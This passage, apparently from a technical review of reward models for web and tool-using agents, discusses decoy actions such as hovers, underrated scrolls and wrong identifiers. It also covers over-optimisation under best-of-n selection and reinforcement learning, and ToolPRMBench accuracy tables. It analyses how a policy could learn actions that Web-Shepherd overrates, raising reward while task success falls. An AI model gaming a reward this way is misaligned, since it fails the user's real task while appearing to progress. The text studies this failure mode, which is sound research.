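| Preferring a hover to the needed click | Worse, because a hover is more likely to appear | Yes, if the policy seldom proposes hovers |
| Accepting a wrong identifier | Somewhat worse, though correct copies also become more common | Yes, if the policy usually copies the number correctly |
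| Scoring a useful scroll too low | Much worse, because more rivals can beat it | Only if the rivals are rare |
| Rewarding a repeated step | Little change if the policy already proposes it often | No |
| Following an invented checklist item | Worse if a new candidate seems to satisfy the item | Sometimes |

The hover is the clearest decoy. A policy may rarely propose a hover, but when one is among the candidates, WebArbiter may choose it over the click.

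Underrating the right action can do even more damage. If each sample has a 40% chance of proposing the scroll and the reward model scores it below every alternative, the agent scrolls only when all the samples propose it. The chance of that is 0.4^n for n samples, or 16% with two and about 1% with five.

An invented checklist item can mislead the agent only at a step where a candidate action appears to satisfy it. Because the checklist stays the same throughout the task, this can happen at any step.

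### Does a higher reward mean a better chance of success?

In the 60 attempts that Kim and colleagues plotted, Web-Shepherd's reward rose steadily in the successes but not in the failures. This is encouraging, since a reward model that often scored mistakes as progress would also give rising scores to many failures. But the curves compare attempts on different pages, so they don't show how well the model ranks actions on the same page, which is what selection requires. Completed checklist items also keep counting towards the score, so almost any attempt that works through its checklist will have a rising curve.

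Kim and colleagues also compared the reward at the final step with task success, after subtracting the average reward of the earlier steps in the same attempt. Attempts with a higher adjusted reward succeeded more often when the 3B Web-Shepherd was the judge, but there was no clear relationship when GPT-4o-mini was. They infer that Web-Shepherd is less susceptible to over-optimisation.

The success rate did not fall in the top group, which suggests that final actions with the very highest rewards were not often decoys. However, the adjustment could hide other errors in the reward model. If Web-Shepherd wrongly gave 0.9 to every step of a failed attempt, the adjusted final reward would be zero, and the attempt would count as a failure with a low reward even though the reward model was wrong throughout.

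The adjusted reward also adds little to the evidence from the curves, because a steadily rising curve ends well above its earlier average and a flat one does not.

Over-optimisation can emerge as selection gets stronger, but Kim and colleagues used five candidates throughout. Their live results show that Web-Shepherd probably helps with five candidates, but not what would happen with 20 or 50. A direct test would run the same tasks with different numbers of candidates and plot the average reward and success rate. If the reward kept rising while success fell, the agent would be over-optimising.

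The inference is even weaker for reinforcement learning, which Kim and colleagues had in mind when they ran this analysis. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. A policy trained on Web-Shepherd's rewards could learn to produce actions that Web-Shepherd overrates, including some that the original policy would almost never propose.

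### Reward models on other agent tasks

A reward model that works on familiar websites may fail elsewhere. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with agents that call software tools instead of operating a browser. Its 984 cases come from four existing test sets. In each case, the reward model is given the task so far and must choose between a right and a wrong action, so guessing scores 50%.

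| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 52.0% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 43.4% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.1% | 68.6% | 35.2% | 45.0% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

Web-Shepherd did no better than guessing. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, scored slightly higher, so the web training apparently did not teach a general ability to judge actions. Some of the weakness may come from the format, because Web-Shepherd expects a web page and a checklist. Three reward models trained on mathematics also averaged only 51% to 53%.

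ToolPRM-GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, had the highest average. That lead comes entirely from BFCL, one of the two test sets that supplied its training data. On the other three sets, it averaged 76%, while GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each averaged about 85%. A strong general judge is therefore the safer choice for unfamiliar tools.

The BFCL results are also puzzling because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of the three models that Li and colleagues used to verify the benchmark's labels, both disagreed with the BFCL labels more than half the time when tested as judges. Some of these labels may be wrong, or the two models may have judged differently when verifying them.

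Some of the cases contain natural decoys. In one, the user asks an agent to copy files into another folder. The wrong action is a copy command with full file paths, which looks sensible but fails because the tool accepts only names in the current folder. The right action is to change folders first. A judge that doesn't account for this restriction will score the wrong command higher, and sampling more candidates makes that command more likely to appear.

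Li and colleagues also used several reward models to choose among eight candidates in GTA and BFCL. Those with higher benchmark accuracy produced larger gains, and those below 50% often made the agent worse. A break-even point near 50% makes sense if the eight candidates include duplicates, because choosing randomly among raw samples is the same as taking one sample. If the agent merges duplicates first, as Web-Shepherd's agent does, the reward model needs higher accuracy to avoid doing harm.
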